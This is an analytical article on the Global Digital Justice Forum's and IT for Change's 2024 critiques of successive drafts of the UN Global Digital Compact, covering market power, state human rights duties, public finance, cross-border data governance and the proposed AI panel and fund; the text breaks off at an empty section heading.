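# The Global Digital Justice Forum's critique of the Global Digital Compact drafts, 2024

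## The Compact, its drafts and the Forum's submissions

The Global Digital Compact is a United Nations agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence. UN member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader document on development, security and UN reform. The Compact contains principles, objectives and commitments on internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and AI, and applies only outside the military domain.

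The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups mostly from developing countries, took part in the consultations from 2023 and commented on several drafts. It complained that governments were far more willing to name the concentration of digital power in a few companies and countries than to commit to addressing it.

### What kind of agreement it is

The Compact is not a treaty, so states did not ratify it and no court can enforce it against a government. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2025) counted 70 commitments in it but criticized it as weak overall, because some of its most ambitious targets came without a plan for meeting them.

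Nothing in the Compact is enforceable, so its wording matters a great deal. In the preamble and principles of a UN text like this, governments record what they recognise or believe. In the action paragraphs that follow, they commit to do particular things. Governments can acknowledge a problem in the first part without committing to do anything about it in the second. In much of its commentary, the Forum checks one part against the other.

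UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, after member states pledged in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, to improve digital cooperation. The compact would be an agreement on shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future. The earlier UN consensus dated from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in 2003 and 2005, which dealt mainly with the internet and its governance. It offered little on AI or on the data economy, which hardly existed at the time. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, a public consultation was open until 30 April 2023, thematic meetings ran from March to June, and Guterres published his own proposals in a policy brief in May.

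Two ambassadors, whom the UN calls co-facilitators, ran the negotiations between governments. Rwanda and Sweden had the job first. Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023, and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia saw the text through to adoption. They chaired the meetings, collected oral and written comments from governments, held separate consultations with companies, civil society and technical bodies, and wrote each new draft. They could not settle a dispute unless governments agreed, or at least stopped objecting.

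The Compact has five objectives:

1. to close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030;
2. to widen inclusion in the digital economy and in its benefits;
3. to foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights;
4. to advance responsible, equitable and interoperable approaches to data governance;
5. to enhance the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

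These follow the wording of the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), which the adopted text keeps. In the first draft, the fifth objective covered emerging technologies in general, including AI, and the fourth was "equitable international data governance". The change to the fourth matters because "international data governance" suggests common rules, while "interoperable" approaches suggest that each country keeps its own rules and makes them compatible enough for data to cross borders. IT for Change, the Indian non-profit that serves as the Forum's secretariat, later based one of its main objections on the word "interoperable".

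### From the Zero Draft to adoption

The co-facilitators sent out the first negotiating text, the Zero Draft, on 1 April 2024. The 13-page draft drew on a February outline and comments on that outline, as IISD's SDG Knowledge Hub reported in *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). Governments went through it in April and early May. The first revision, Rev 1, followed on 15 May. IISD's SDG Knowledge Hub (2024) listed section-by-section readings for 6 and 7 June and further meetings two weeks later. Rev 2 is dated 26 June (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024).

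Rev 3, dated 11 July, went to governments under the UN's silence procedure, in which the co-facilitators circulate a text that counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. A state that objects "breaks silence" on particular clauses, and only those clauses go back into negotiation. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the research group DNSRF, traced the UN's use of the method to the pandemic and described it as a way to ease and speed up approval.

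Under the silence procedure, a passage stands unless a government objects to it specifically, despite the effort and diplomatic consequences, whereas in an ordinary reading the drafters have to find support for it. Civil society groups cannot break silence themselves. From July onward, a group that wanted different wording had to persuade a government to object or persuade the co-facilitators to rewrite a clause that someone had already reopened.

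Under the silence procedure, delegations had until 3 pm New York time on 16 July to object to Rev 3. Several did, as IISD's SDG Knowledge Hub reported in *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024). Three days after the deadline, ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) noted that the UN had not published the text, though it had published every earlier revision.

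The best date for Rev 4 is 27 August, which gave governments about two days to object to it. On 28 August Fiona Alexander posted a copy to a mailing list at ICANN, the US-based body that coordinates internet domain names. The file name included the date 27 August and a reference to the silence procedure. In the thread that Alexander (2024) began, Wolfgang Kleinwächter gave the deadline for objections as 29 August at 15:00.

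Another version, dated 6 September, appeared later on the same list, and Wainaina and Marani wrote in *A New Era in Digital Governance* (2024) that the co-facilitators published a final text shortly before the summit. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) treats the fourth revision (Rev 4) as the text that states adopted. Because other versions followed it, a phrase in Rev 4 is good evidence for the adopted wording but not proof of it.

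By the Foundation's account, more than ten states broke silence before the summit, and the sharpest clashes were over cross-border data flows and the military use of technology. The last obstacle came at the opening of the summit, when Russia, supported by Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, proposed an amendment to the Pact that would have barred the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, for a motion by the Republic of the Congo to take no action on the amendment. Member states then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, without a vote. The Compact's first review is due in 2027.

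The negotiation took less than six months from Zero Draft to adoption. IT for Change thought this too short. In a Bot Populi article after the adoption, it argued that the subject needed far wider deliberation and that a third phase of WSIS, with plenaries and caucuses open to civil society, would have been appropriate. It also granted that rules for fast-moving technology cannot wait indefinitely.

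### The Forum and its opening position

The Forum named fifteen members in its submission to the 2023 consultation. They include feminist networks (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), a trade union federation (Public Services International), groups that monitor corporations (SOMO, in the Netherlands, and the ETC Group), and development organisations such as Third World Network, Social Watch and Oxfam International. IT for Change is both a member and the secretariat. The membership includes Northern organisations, and a statement published by APC, an internet rights network, during the 2025 review of WSIS describes the Forum as Southern organisations and their Northern allies. The coalition continued after the negotiations, and in October 2025 it commented on another draft in its *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025).

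The Global Digital Justice Forum's 2023 *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* predates the drafts, so it shows what the coalition wanted before it had a text to respond to. Six other organisations, most of them Latin American, endorsed it. It covers eight themes, including connectivity, data protection, AI and a feminist approach to the digital transition. For most themes, the Forum described a problem, set principles and goals, and made separate demands of the UN system and national governments.

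The Forum's central position was that the Compact should reject outright the "equal footing" model of multistakeholder governance, in which companies have the same standing as governments. In its view, this model had given large technology companies an illegitimate role in making policy. The Tunis Agenda, the main outcome of the 2005 summit, uses the phrase differently, to mean that governments should be on an equal footing with one another so that all of them can carry out their roles in international internet policy. The Forum wanted to keep that principle.

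The Forum claimed "a strong and central role" for civil society and social movements, rather than leaving decisions to governments alone, and proposed a democratic framework based on human rights. It called the digital divide "fundamentally a development divide". On this view, connecting people to a network owned by a few foreign companies would not close it. Some of the resulting demands were large: a compulsory levy on dominant digital firms to pay for public infrastructure in developing countries, a binding global framework on digital human rights, and the re-establishment of ICANN as an international body similar to the Red Cross.

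The Forum repeated much of this on 13 February 2024, when the co-facilitators held an online consultation with civil society. Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of IT for Change spoke for both organisations (IT for Change, 2024) and listed nine demands (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2024). Four were for a treaty process or binding rules on digital human rights, data, the accountability of large technology companies and AI. The Forum also wanted dedicated public finance for digital infrastructure and the levy, which it had called a Digital Development Tax since its 2023 submission. It sought a mechanism for sharing the benefits of data, modelled on the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the gains from genetic resources. The last two demands were for international control of the internet's core resources and for digital development that serves gender equality and the environment.

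A non-binding annex could not have delivered most of this directly. It cannot levy a tax or impose rules on AI developers, and can at most commit governments to start negotiating an agreement that would. The Forum partly allowed for this, since it wrote of "initiating" a treaty process and winning consensus for a mandate. Ten weeks later, IT for Change's own writers called a binding agreement on data and AI rights unlikely in the near term and welcomed a proposed UN advisory service on digital human rights as a practical interim step.

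On 23 February the co-facilitators circulated an outline of the Compact's "structural elements", with a deadline of 8 March for written comments. IT for Change (2024) submitted a response that day on the Forum's behalf. The Forum wanted the Compact to name global equity, justice and the well-being of all as overarching goals, and its preamble to make meaningful democratic participation the foundation of digital governance. It asked the drafters to acknowledge that digitalisation can worsen inequality. It also suggested that the Compact record the present state of affairs on each issue, so that governments would have a baseline for planning the changes needed.

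The outline had grouped its commitments under four headings. The Zero Draft, which followed a little over five weeks later, had five objectives. The new one was inclusion in the digital economy, a subject central to the Forum's work. The co-facilitators credited the comments they had received only in general terms, so it is impossible to say whether the Forum contributed to the addition.

### Who wrote which comments

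Seven texts carry the critique of the drafts and of the result. Some speak for the coalition and some for IT for Change alone.

| Date (2024) | Text | Draft addressed | In whose name |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Text suggestions | Zero Draft | The Forum |
| 24 April | Commentary | Zero Draft | Four authors from IT for Change |
| 21 May | Oral input | Rev 1 | The Forum |
| 15 August | Rejoinder to an open letter | Rev 3 | The Forum |
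| 22 August | Oral statement | Rev 3 | The Forum and IT for Change |
| Between 27 August and adoption | Commentary | Rev 4 | IT for Change |
| 14 October | Article | Adopted text | IT for Change |

Only a summary of the April text suggestions is available, on the Global Digital Justice Forum's home page. The Forum wanted the draft to include the right of peoples to self-determination, and it wanted economic, social and cultural development to be central to any international digital regime. The fullest available argument about the Zero Draft is therefore a commentary by Anita Gurumurthy, Nandini Chami, Shreeja Sen and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf, which the South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, published the same month. The commentary also invokes self-determination, so the two texts share a line of thought, but the other members of the Forum did not sign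 it, and its details are IT for Change's own.

In its short May text, *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Global Digital Justice Forum described Rev 1 as more ambitious than the Zero Draft but named three areas where the commitments fell short. IT for Change's list of Forum documents includes no comment on Rev 2 of the Compact, though it includes one on Rev 2 of the Pact for the Future, which was negotiated separately and had its own numbered drafts.

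The August rejoinder was unusual among the Global Digital Justice Forum's submissions because it defended the draft against technical experts who feared that the Compact would centralise control of the internet. A week later the Forum resumed its criticism when Ashraf, again speaking for both organisations, listed five gaps in Rev 3. IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024) summarises these as development finance, the sustainability of the digital transition, data governance, the WSIS mandate and human rights.

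The commentary on Rev 4, Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact Back-sliding to a Failed Free Market Playbook* (2024), is the longest and angriest of the seven. It acknowledges Richard Hill, president of the Association for Proper Internet Governance, for his review and contributions. Earlier commentary had credited Rev 1 with ambition, but this one criticised Rev 4 for setting lofty aims in its opening paragraphs while proposing an economic programme that left existing inequalities in place.

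## Corporate power, state duties and public funding

Market power is the best topic for testing the Forum's central charge, because one clause about it remains in the text from Rev 1 through the adopted Compact.

### The market-power clause

None of the ten principles for digital cooperation in the United Nations Zero Draft mentioned market power. The closest was a principle on innovation, which offered benefits for businesses "regardless of size". In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the London-based human rights organisation Global Partners Digital regretted that the draft did not mention combating concentrated power and market dominance. Six days later, IT for Change made the same point at greater length in its commentary for the South Centre. It noted that the United States and China account for about 90 percent of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms.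 It also cited Correa and colleagues, who had suggested in 2023 that the Compact could start moving states towards antitrust rules that would allow smaller firms in developing countries to grow.

Rev 1 of the Compact added a clause in paragraph 8(f) stating that inclusion in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The Forum welcomed the addition, though other groups had also asked for something similar. Rev 2 and Rev 3 changed little except that "inclusion" became "equitable and meaningful inclusion". IT for Change cited the clause again from Rev 4, and the United Nations page for the adopted annex has it in the Rev 3 wording, so it stayed in the text through two rounds of the silence procedure.

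The clause may have lasted because it does not specify who should tackle these concentrations, or how. In the milder promise that follows, governments will "aim to ensure" that the gains are shared fairly, without widening existing gaps. In Rev 1 and Rev 2, governments also recognised "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it", but that phrase was gone by Rev 3.

Writing on Bot Populi about Rev 4, IT for Change complained that the ambition had no "corresponding commitments". Rev 3's digital economy commitments mostly support this criticism. Governments commit to supporting good regulatory frameworks, assessing countries' needs, keeping supply chains stable, sharing knowledge and encouraging start-ups, but not to enforcing competition law, reviewing mergers or opening dominant platforms to rivals.

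Two passages partly address the complaint. From Rev 2 onward, governments commit to a digital environment in which small firms can "access and compete in the digital economy". Rev 3 also added "fair competition" to its description of a good regulatory framework, but in a paragraph that states what governments recognize and commits them to nothing. The complaint therefore holds in a slightly weaker form, because governments promised to help small firms enter the market but made no promise about the large firms already there. In its May statement on Rev 1, the Forum asked for duties on human rights and room to pursue industrial policy, but did not propose a competition clause.

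### States' duties over companies

In paragraph 21 of the Zero Draft's human rights section, governments commit to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, establishing safeguards against harm to human rights and strengthening the protection of children. In paragraph 23, they call on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means checking their own operations for harm to people's rights, and to provide remedies when harm occurs.

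IT for Change found that the draft neither committed governments to regulate companies for compliance with human rights nor mentioned extraterritorial obligations. Such obligations would require a state to prevent companies based on its territory from violating rights in other countries. They matter most to countries that host few large platforms and use many foreign ones. IT for Change also noted that governments were willing to promise lawful rules on surveillance and encryption but showed less zeal about the abuse of market power.

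When the Global Digital Justice Forum raised the first objection again in May, against Rev 1, it borrowed the language of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed these principles in 2011. They rest on three pillars: states' duty to protect people from abuse, companies' responsibility to respect rights, and victims' access to remedy. The Forum's two requests follow the first two principles almost word for word:

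| Guiding Principles | What the Forum found missing from Rev 1 |
|---|---|
| Principle 1: states must protect against abuse by companies within their territory or jurisdiction, through policies, legislation, regulation and adjudication | Explicit directions on states' duty to prevent abuse by companies within their territory or jurisdiction |
| Principle 2: states should set out clearly that they expect companies domiciled there to respect human rights throughout their operations | States' duty to set out that same expectation |

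There is one small difference. Principle 2 uses "should", and the Forum turned it into a duty.

Rev 1 already invoked the Guiding Principles, but this does not answer the objection, because the draft leaves governments' own duty under them unstated. Paragraph 22 calls on "the private sector" to uphold the Principles, and paragraph 25 cites them again in calling on companies to provide remedies.

The Forum overlooked part of paragraph 23(b), in which governments commit to protect individuals against "violations and abuses" of their rights in the digital space. In UN usage, states commit violations, while private actors, including companies, can commit abuses. The paragraph therefore implicitly covers much of Principle 1. The United Nations text of Rev 2 added "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". However, no draft up to Rev 3 contained anything like Principle 2, and the call on companies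 softened slightly, from "uphold" the Guiding Principles to "apply" them.

The Guiding Principles provide less support for the Forum's position on companies' conduct abroad. According to their official commentary, international human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do in other countries, but it does not generally forbid this either, provided the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction. The commentary also cites strong policy reasons for states to make their expectations clear. IT for Change's April demand for extraterritorial obligations therefore went beyond the Guiding Principles. The Forum's May request stayed within them except for the word "duty", because an expectation about companies' conduct "throughout their operations" covers foreign operations without obliging the home state to police them.

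In its *Virtual Consultation on the Pact for the Future* (2024), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for legislation imposing a binding duty of care on transnational corporations across their entire value chains, including their online operations. This request concerned the Pact rather than the Global Digital Compact itself.

The Forum also thought that Rev 1 protected too few kinds of rights. It read the concrete commitments as covering bias, discrimination and violations over the life of a product, but leaving out livelihoods, the environment, decent work and guarantees for citizens who use public services. IT for Change made the same criticism of Rev 4, with labour conditions in AI supply chains as its first example. It also wanted the Compact to address trade and patent rules that, in its view, keep most of the world from sharing in the benefits of science. The principles in every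 draft do include economic, social and cultural rights, so the objection is again that the commitments do not go as far as the principles.

### Shutdowns, surveillance and encryption

In August the Forum turned to abuses by governments and faulted Rev 3 on internet shutdowns, surveillance and encryption. Its complaint about shutdowns is hard to reconcile with the United Nations text of Rev 3, in which governments commit to refrain from shutdowns and from "measures that target Internet access". Any restriction has to comply with international law, including the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. This wording was stronger than that of the Zero Draft, which had the same four principles but mentioned only shutdowns.

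The Zero Draft required laws on surveillance and encryption to be consistent with standards on privacy, freedom of expression, due process, access to information and effective recourse. From Rev 1 onward, the drafts required only compliance with international law. A government could read that as including all the earlier standards, but the drafts no longer listed them. No draft up to Rev 3 ruled out mass surveillance or committed governments to protect strong encryption.

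The criticism of the shutdown clause applied more strongly to Rev 4. DNSRF reported that Rev 4 dropped the four principles and required restrictions to accord with "national legislation" and comply with international law. National legislation is a weak safeguard against a government that can write it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, later observed that the Compact text still called on governments to refrain from shutdowns but included no consequences for those that ignored it and no reference to human rights norms.

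Even so, the pledge may have some use. In *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social performance, pointed out that network operators can now cite an intergovernmental pledge when officials press them to cut off users' access.

### Ownership and industrial policy

The Forum and IT for Change also made demands about who owns digital infrastructure and who can build an industry on it, because better rules for foreign platforms would still leave developing countries dependent on those platforms.

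IT for Change objected to the Zero Draft's description of digital public infrastructure as "shared digital systems". A single company can own a system that everyone shares. IT for Change argued that a right to digital innovation requires public ownership and control of core infrastructure, which should be "people-owned and operated". The drafts neither adopt nor exclude public ownership. They recognise "multiple models" and leave each society to develop systems according to its own needs.

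There is a case for leaving the matter open, because public ownership can give a government a great deal of power over citizens. The Forum recognised this danger in February when it asked for checks on "state excesses". Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, another of the specialists in Hendrix, warned that a narrow, top-down approach to digital public goods could lead to government or corporate control of digital public services. She wanted the definition to include community-run platforms. IT for Change's phrase about people's ownership may mean something similar, but its commentary did not explain how such ownership would work.

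The industrial demands responded to Rev 1's commitment by governments to foster a "non-discriminatory" digital environment. A foreign company could cite that phrase against a country that favoured its own start-ups, for instance in government contracts. The Forum wanted the text to recognise that countries may protect "fledgling digital industries" without breaching the commitment. This is the infant-industry argument, that new firms need temporary protection until they can compete with established ones. It faces the usual objection that governments find it hard to pick the right firms and harder to withdraw the protection, while customers pay more in the meantime. Rev 2 and Rev 3 kept "non-discriminatory" and added the language about small firms, but not the exception for fledgling industries.

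The drafts offered technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of a technology decide whether to share it and at what price. The Forum argued that transfers of data and AI technology work only if flexible intellectual property rules let domestic firms absorb what they receive. In its statement on the Pact, it asked governments to use the flexibilities already in international rules. IT for Change also objected to trade rules that stop governments from inspecting source code in the public interest. The revisions did not move towards the Forum's position. Rev 1 removed the word "voluntary" from one reference to technology transfer but added "mutually agreed terms" to another, and Rev 2 added intellectual property to the legal protections for data.

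These demands rested on a claim about rights. IT for Change and the Forum both invoked self-determination in April, and IT for Change quoted the UN Declaration on the Right to Development, under which peoples freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. If that right covers the digital economy, a country has a right to shelter its industry and needs no exemption from a trade principle. Rev 1 added the right to development to its human rights principle, and the later drafts kept it, but no draft up to Rev 3 included self-determination in its principles or commitments.

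### Environmental responsibilities

In its August statement, the Forum also asked for differentiated environmental responsibilities. The idea comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which states agreed that they all shared responsibility for the environment, but that richer countries had more of it because they had caused more of the damage and had more money to repair it. In digital technology, this would put most of the burden on the countries whose companies run the largest data centres and whose consumers replace their devices most often.

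The drafts used a collective "we" for environmental commitments, which weakened over successive drafts. The Zero Draft had a goal of carbon-neutral equipment and mobile devices. Rev 2 aimed for digital infrastructure, including data centres, designed to be able to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Rev 3 dropped that target and aimed only for sustainable design. It still acknowledged that digital infrastructure consumes substantial resources and produces significant carbon emissions and electronic waste, but the adopted principle on sustainability omits this acknowledgement.

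### Public money or private investment

All of this costs money, and the drafts looked largely to companies for it. In the Zero Draft, governments recognised that connecting everyone to the internet would need investment from governments and others, "in particular the private sector". Rev 1 added blended finance, in which public or charitable money takes on part of the risk so that private investors will join a project. The later changes mostly weakened measurable goals or gave companies a larger role:

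| Subject | Zero Draft | Rev 1 | Rev 2 | Rev 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance for connecting 2.6 billion people | "Innovative" mechanisms | Innovative and blended | Innovative and blended | Innovative and blended |
| Price of basic broadband | Under 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent | Same | Same | Within reach of the "widest section of the population" |
| Minimum speed | 10 megabits per second | Same | "Sufficient speeds" | "Sufficient speeds" |
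| Investment in AI for development | Public and private, in pooled funds | Public and private, with a special call on companies | Public and private | Mainly private and philanthropic |

IT for Change argued that the world had already tried relying on the market. It cited 2023 figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Only 5 percent of the world's population lived outside mobile broadband coverage (the "coverage gap"), but another 38 percent lived within coverage and did not use mobile internet (the "usage gap"). Between 2014 and 2020, the number of Africans in the usage gap rose even as coverage spread. Affordability was one reason. As of 2023, more than half the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had missed a UN target of keeping the price of a gigabyte of mobile data under 2 percent of average monthly income.

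These figures are good evidence that building networks does not by itself get people online, but they are weaker evidence against private investment. Networks now reach 95 percent of people, and commercial operators paid for much of that expansion. A publicly owned network would face the same usage gap if its customers could not afford a phone or did not know how to use one. The figures most directly support public spending on affordability and skills, whoever owns the networks. From that point of view, the loss of the price target in Rev 3 was serious, and IT for Change's discussion of affordability in Rev 4 did not mention it.

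Private investors also have money that many governments lack. According to the Forum's own later figures, global public debt has reached 100 trillion dollars, and 25 of 54 countries in one comparison spend more on interest than on health and food security. A government in that position could wait years for a network if it refused private capital. The Forum, however, argued that market-first finance had deepened the debt crisis and that the money should come from aid and taxes.

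IT for Change had a stronger argument about AI, where the supply of infrastructure is in question. Few firms can afford the computing power needed to build large models, and venture capital tends to go to those firms. IT for Change cited a Meta translation model covering 200 languages, 54 of them African. The local organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, yet Meta's announcement drove investment away from local businesses. One case doesn't prove a general pattern, but it shows how private investors can overlook the better product. IT for Change wanted public computing infrastructure and publicly funded models instead.

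To raise the money, the Forum proposed a Digital Development Tax on dominant digital firms. Its February 2024 statement said the proceeds would go into a democratically governed Digital Solidarity Fund. The Forum and IT for Change credit the idea to the UN Secretary-General. They argue that companies that grew rich on an open internet should help connect people who are still offline. Neither the February statement nor the Rev 4 commentary set a rate, defined which firms would count as dominant or explained who would collect the tax. IT for Change also mentioned a possible global tax on financial transactions and wanted official aid to contribute.

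### Company duties and finance after adoption

The adopted Compact contains more than a hundred state commitments, by Rydzak's count, and ten requests to technology companies. It asks them to apply the Guiding Principles, carry out due diligence, prevent and remedy abuse, give researchers access to data and disclose more about their systems. Rydzak called the requests "soft commandments" and was most doubtful about the one asking companies to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks", which he read as an invitation to self-regulation. Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management, an investment firm, shared that worry but expected the Compact to help investors, who could now press many companies for the same things. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, judged in *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future* that the text as a whole did not set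 out states' human rights obligations robustly enough, which is close to what the Forum had said in May.

The adopted text follows the drafts on finance. It calls for a mix of public, private and multilateral resources, calls on governments to give digital projects a larger place in their aid, and invites companies and foundations to consider pledges. It does not include a Digital Development Tax. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, also writing in Hendrix, saw a "significant erosion" of commitments to international solidarity funding outside AI, although she thought it something of a triumph that governments had agreed on anything.

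The Forum had hoped that the Fourth International Conference on Financing for Development, held in Seville in mid-2025, would set financing targets. In *No digital justice without fiscal justice*, an appeal to participants in the 2025 WSIS review, it expressed disappointment that negotiators had weakened the language on debt, tax and development finance, and that the outcome lacked "meaningful action-oriented commitments". It noted that donor countries' aid remained at 0.37 percent of their national income, about half the target they had accepted long before.

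The appeal was also more specific about where public money might come from than the Forum's 2024 statements were. According to the appeal, the World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions cost 56 billion dollars in potential tariff revenue between 2017 and 2020, 48 billion of it in developing countries and 8 billion in the least developed. The appeal still listed the Digital Development Tax first, but it also called for a UN tax convention without exemptions for the digital economy, country-by-country reports of the taxes companies pay, and an end to the taxes on social media and mobile money that some governments charge their own citizens.

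## Data rights, cross-border data flows and AI

Besides a tax that would give developing countries part of what digital companies earn, the Forum wanted those countries and their communities to have rights over the data behind the earnings. Its idea of data rights goes beyond personal privacy to include communities' control over data about them, a share in the benefits, and a duty on companies to share some of the data they hold. In the submission IT for Change made on its behalf in March 2024, the Forum called for a "democratically-negotiated, equitable data governance regime".

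Privacy law mostly protects individuals. A company that collects soil and harvest records from thousands of farms can learn things about a region that no single farm's records would show. Even if every farmer consented and none of the records are sensitive, the region has no claim on what the company earns from them. In February, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed sharing the benefits of data through a mechanism like the Nagoya Protocol's.

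The drafts did more for privacy than for these collective claims. In the United Nations Zero Draft, governments promised to let "individuals and groups" take part in controlling their personal data, and Rev 1 changed this to an ability to give and withdraw consent. Both drafts also provided for "data commons", pools of data that states and communities could use for their own development. IT for Change objected in its South Centre commentary that the Zero Draft did not settle who would govern these pools or how communities with overlapping interests would decide on access. Rev 2 replaced the commons with "open data initiatives", and Rev 3 added that all stakeholders, including communities, would create and manage them, but none of these provisions gave communities a claim to the profits.

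### From free flow to a working group

Paragraph 42 of the Zero Draft committed governments to implement "Data Free Flow with Trust" by 2030. Under this idea, which the G20 had backed in its 2019 Osaka Declaration, data should cross borders freely as long as privacy and security safeguards are in place. Paragraph 41 included the aim to "maximize data flows". IT for Change replied that unless governments also broke up data monopolies, freer flows would keep developing countries at the bottom of the market, supplying data and buying back the products others made with it.

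Rev 1 dropped the commitment to the named concept and the aim of maximising flows. Much of the idea remained in paragraph 45 of the United Nations text, under which governments would find ways "to enable data to flow with trust". Under a new paragraph 44, the President of the General Assembly would appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, to start work on "a framework for international data governance" during the session that began in September 2024. They would seek consensus by 2030 on principles and common standards for collecting, storing, using and transferring data.

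In May the Global Digital Justice Forum called this process "a good move". Since February, the coalition had wanted governments to negotiate data rules together. IT for Change later pointed out that without international rules, powerful countries could choose whichever forum suited them. The United States, for instance, had long treated data governance as trade policy.

Later drafts scaled back the process. Rev 2 allowed the co-facilitators to wait until the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026, and changed the "framework" to "arrangements" that "could" include common standards. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) called this lighter text. Rev 3 replaced the co-facilitators with a working group under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body of governments that also follows up on WSIS. The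 group would hold a dialogue and report to the Assembly with recommendations.

The Forum lost a negotiation between governments, but it gained from Rev 3 of the United Nations text, which put "considerations of sharing the benefits of data" on the group's agenda. No earlier draft had made that a subject for the data talks. Paragraph 48 of the adopted Compact, which ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces, keeps the Rev 3 mandate almost word for word.

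### The dispute over interoperable data governance

The data section included the word "interoperable" from the start. In paragraph 33 of the Zero Draft, governments recognised that "equitable and interoperable data governance is essential to advance development objectives". IT for Change misquoted this in its April commentary as "equitable and international data governance", which makes it look like a call for common rules. The error did not hide IT for Change's view, since it warned elsewhere in the commentary against an "uncritical celebration of openness and interoperability".

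IT for Change made the full argument in its own name, in its Bot Populi commentary on Rev 4. It considered technical interoperability useful. This is when computer systems share formats and protocols, so one hospital can read another's records. Data governance also includes consumers' rights, the rules for handling data, and the authorities that supervise companies and enforce those rules. Countries settle these matters differently, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that even G20 members define sensitive data in very different ways.

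IT for Change feared that pressure for compatible rules would lead countries to adopt the lowest standard that everyone could accept, or to copy a powerful neighbour's rules. It cited critics of the push for African countries to mirror the EU's data protection law regardless of their own values and economies. It also argued that privacy safeguards do not determine who profits from data, and that without an accepted way to value data, a country cannot claim a fair share when its data crosses the border.

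Its main example was genetic sequence data. Scientists who sequence the DNA of a plant or microbe can upload the sequence to the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, a network of public databases that anyone can use, even anonymously. A drug company can then use the sequence to develop and patent a product without handling the organism. The Nagoya Protocol lets the country of origin control access to its genetic resources and claim a share of the gains, but the databases run no background checks on submitters or sequences, so the country may never learn that anyone used its resources. Adapting an article from Third World Network, another Forum member, IT for Change argued that interoperability would increase this risk of "biopiracy".

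In the example, a country can lose out because access is open without conditions. Compatible rules might even help. If every database recorded where a sequence came from and passed that information on to users, countries could trace commercial use and claim their share. This would work only if the databases' home countries all required it. Open access also benefits researchers in poorer countries, who can use the sequences for free.

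Supporters of interoperable governance worry about the cost of incompatible rules. A large platform can hire lawyers in every market, but a ten-person firm that sells software in five countries may have to leave some of them. Every draft up to Rev 3 singled out smaller firms as likely to benefit from cross-border flows. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* adds that compatible frameworks could make privacy protection more consistent across borders and rules more predictable, and could ease access to data for development. The Internet Society, a non-profit, recommended keeping the principle on interoperable systems and compatible governance in its list of proposed edits, *Global Digital Compact — Rev.2 Matrix* (2024), and praised the principle's "good emphasis". Compatible rules matter particularly to poorer countries with small markets, because foreign firms may not bother to learn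 their rules and their own start-ups need customers abroad.

Compatible rules lower costs for everyone who moves data, and the biggest companies move the most, so both sides may be right. IT for Change overstated its case when it treated trusted data flows as a universal prescription, because the clause on data flows in Rev 3 requires respect for "applicable legal frameworks", and a country can keep its own law and still make it compatible with others. The worry about whose rules become the model is harder to answer. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, similarly argues that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them and leave everyone else to pay for adapting. Poorer countries therefore benefit more from compatible rules when they help to write them. Neither side offered much evidence on how the gains from data are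 actually divided.

### The AI panel, dialogue and fund

In February, the Forum had asked for a binding framework for AI. Developers would have to assess risks to human rights, peace and security before and after release, and their systems would have to meet a high standard of explainability. The drafts proposed a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a fund, and all three proposals changed considerably between April and July.

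| Proposal | Zero Draft | Rev 1 | Rev 2 | Rev 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months on risks and opportunities, with early warnings as necessary | Adds other emerging technologies; drops the schedule and early warnings | AI only; annual reports | Assessments to promote scientific understanding; no schedule |
| Global dialogue | Annual, with experts from government institutes, companies, academia and civil society | A contact group of government experts, meeting annually | Annual, between governments, with input from others | Governments and all relevant stakeholders; no set frequency |
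| Global Fund for AI | 100 million dollars at launch in 2025, from voluntary contributions | Same amount | No amount | No fund; "innovative financing options" instead |

In April, IT for Change welcomed the panel as timely and valued it as an early warning system. Rev 1 removed that function three weeks later. The panel could still inform governments, but no later draft through Rev 3 gave it the job of alerting them quickly.

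### Computing power and local models

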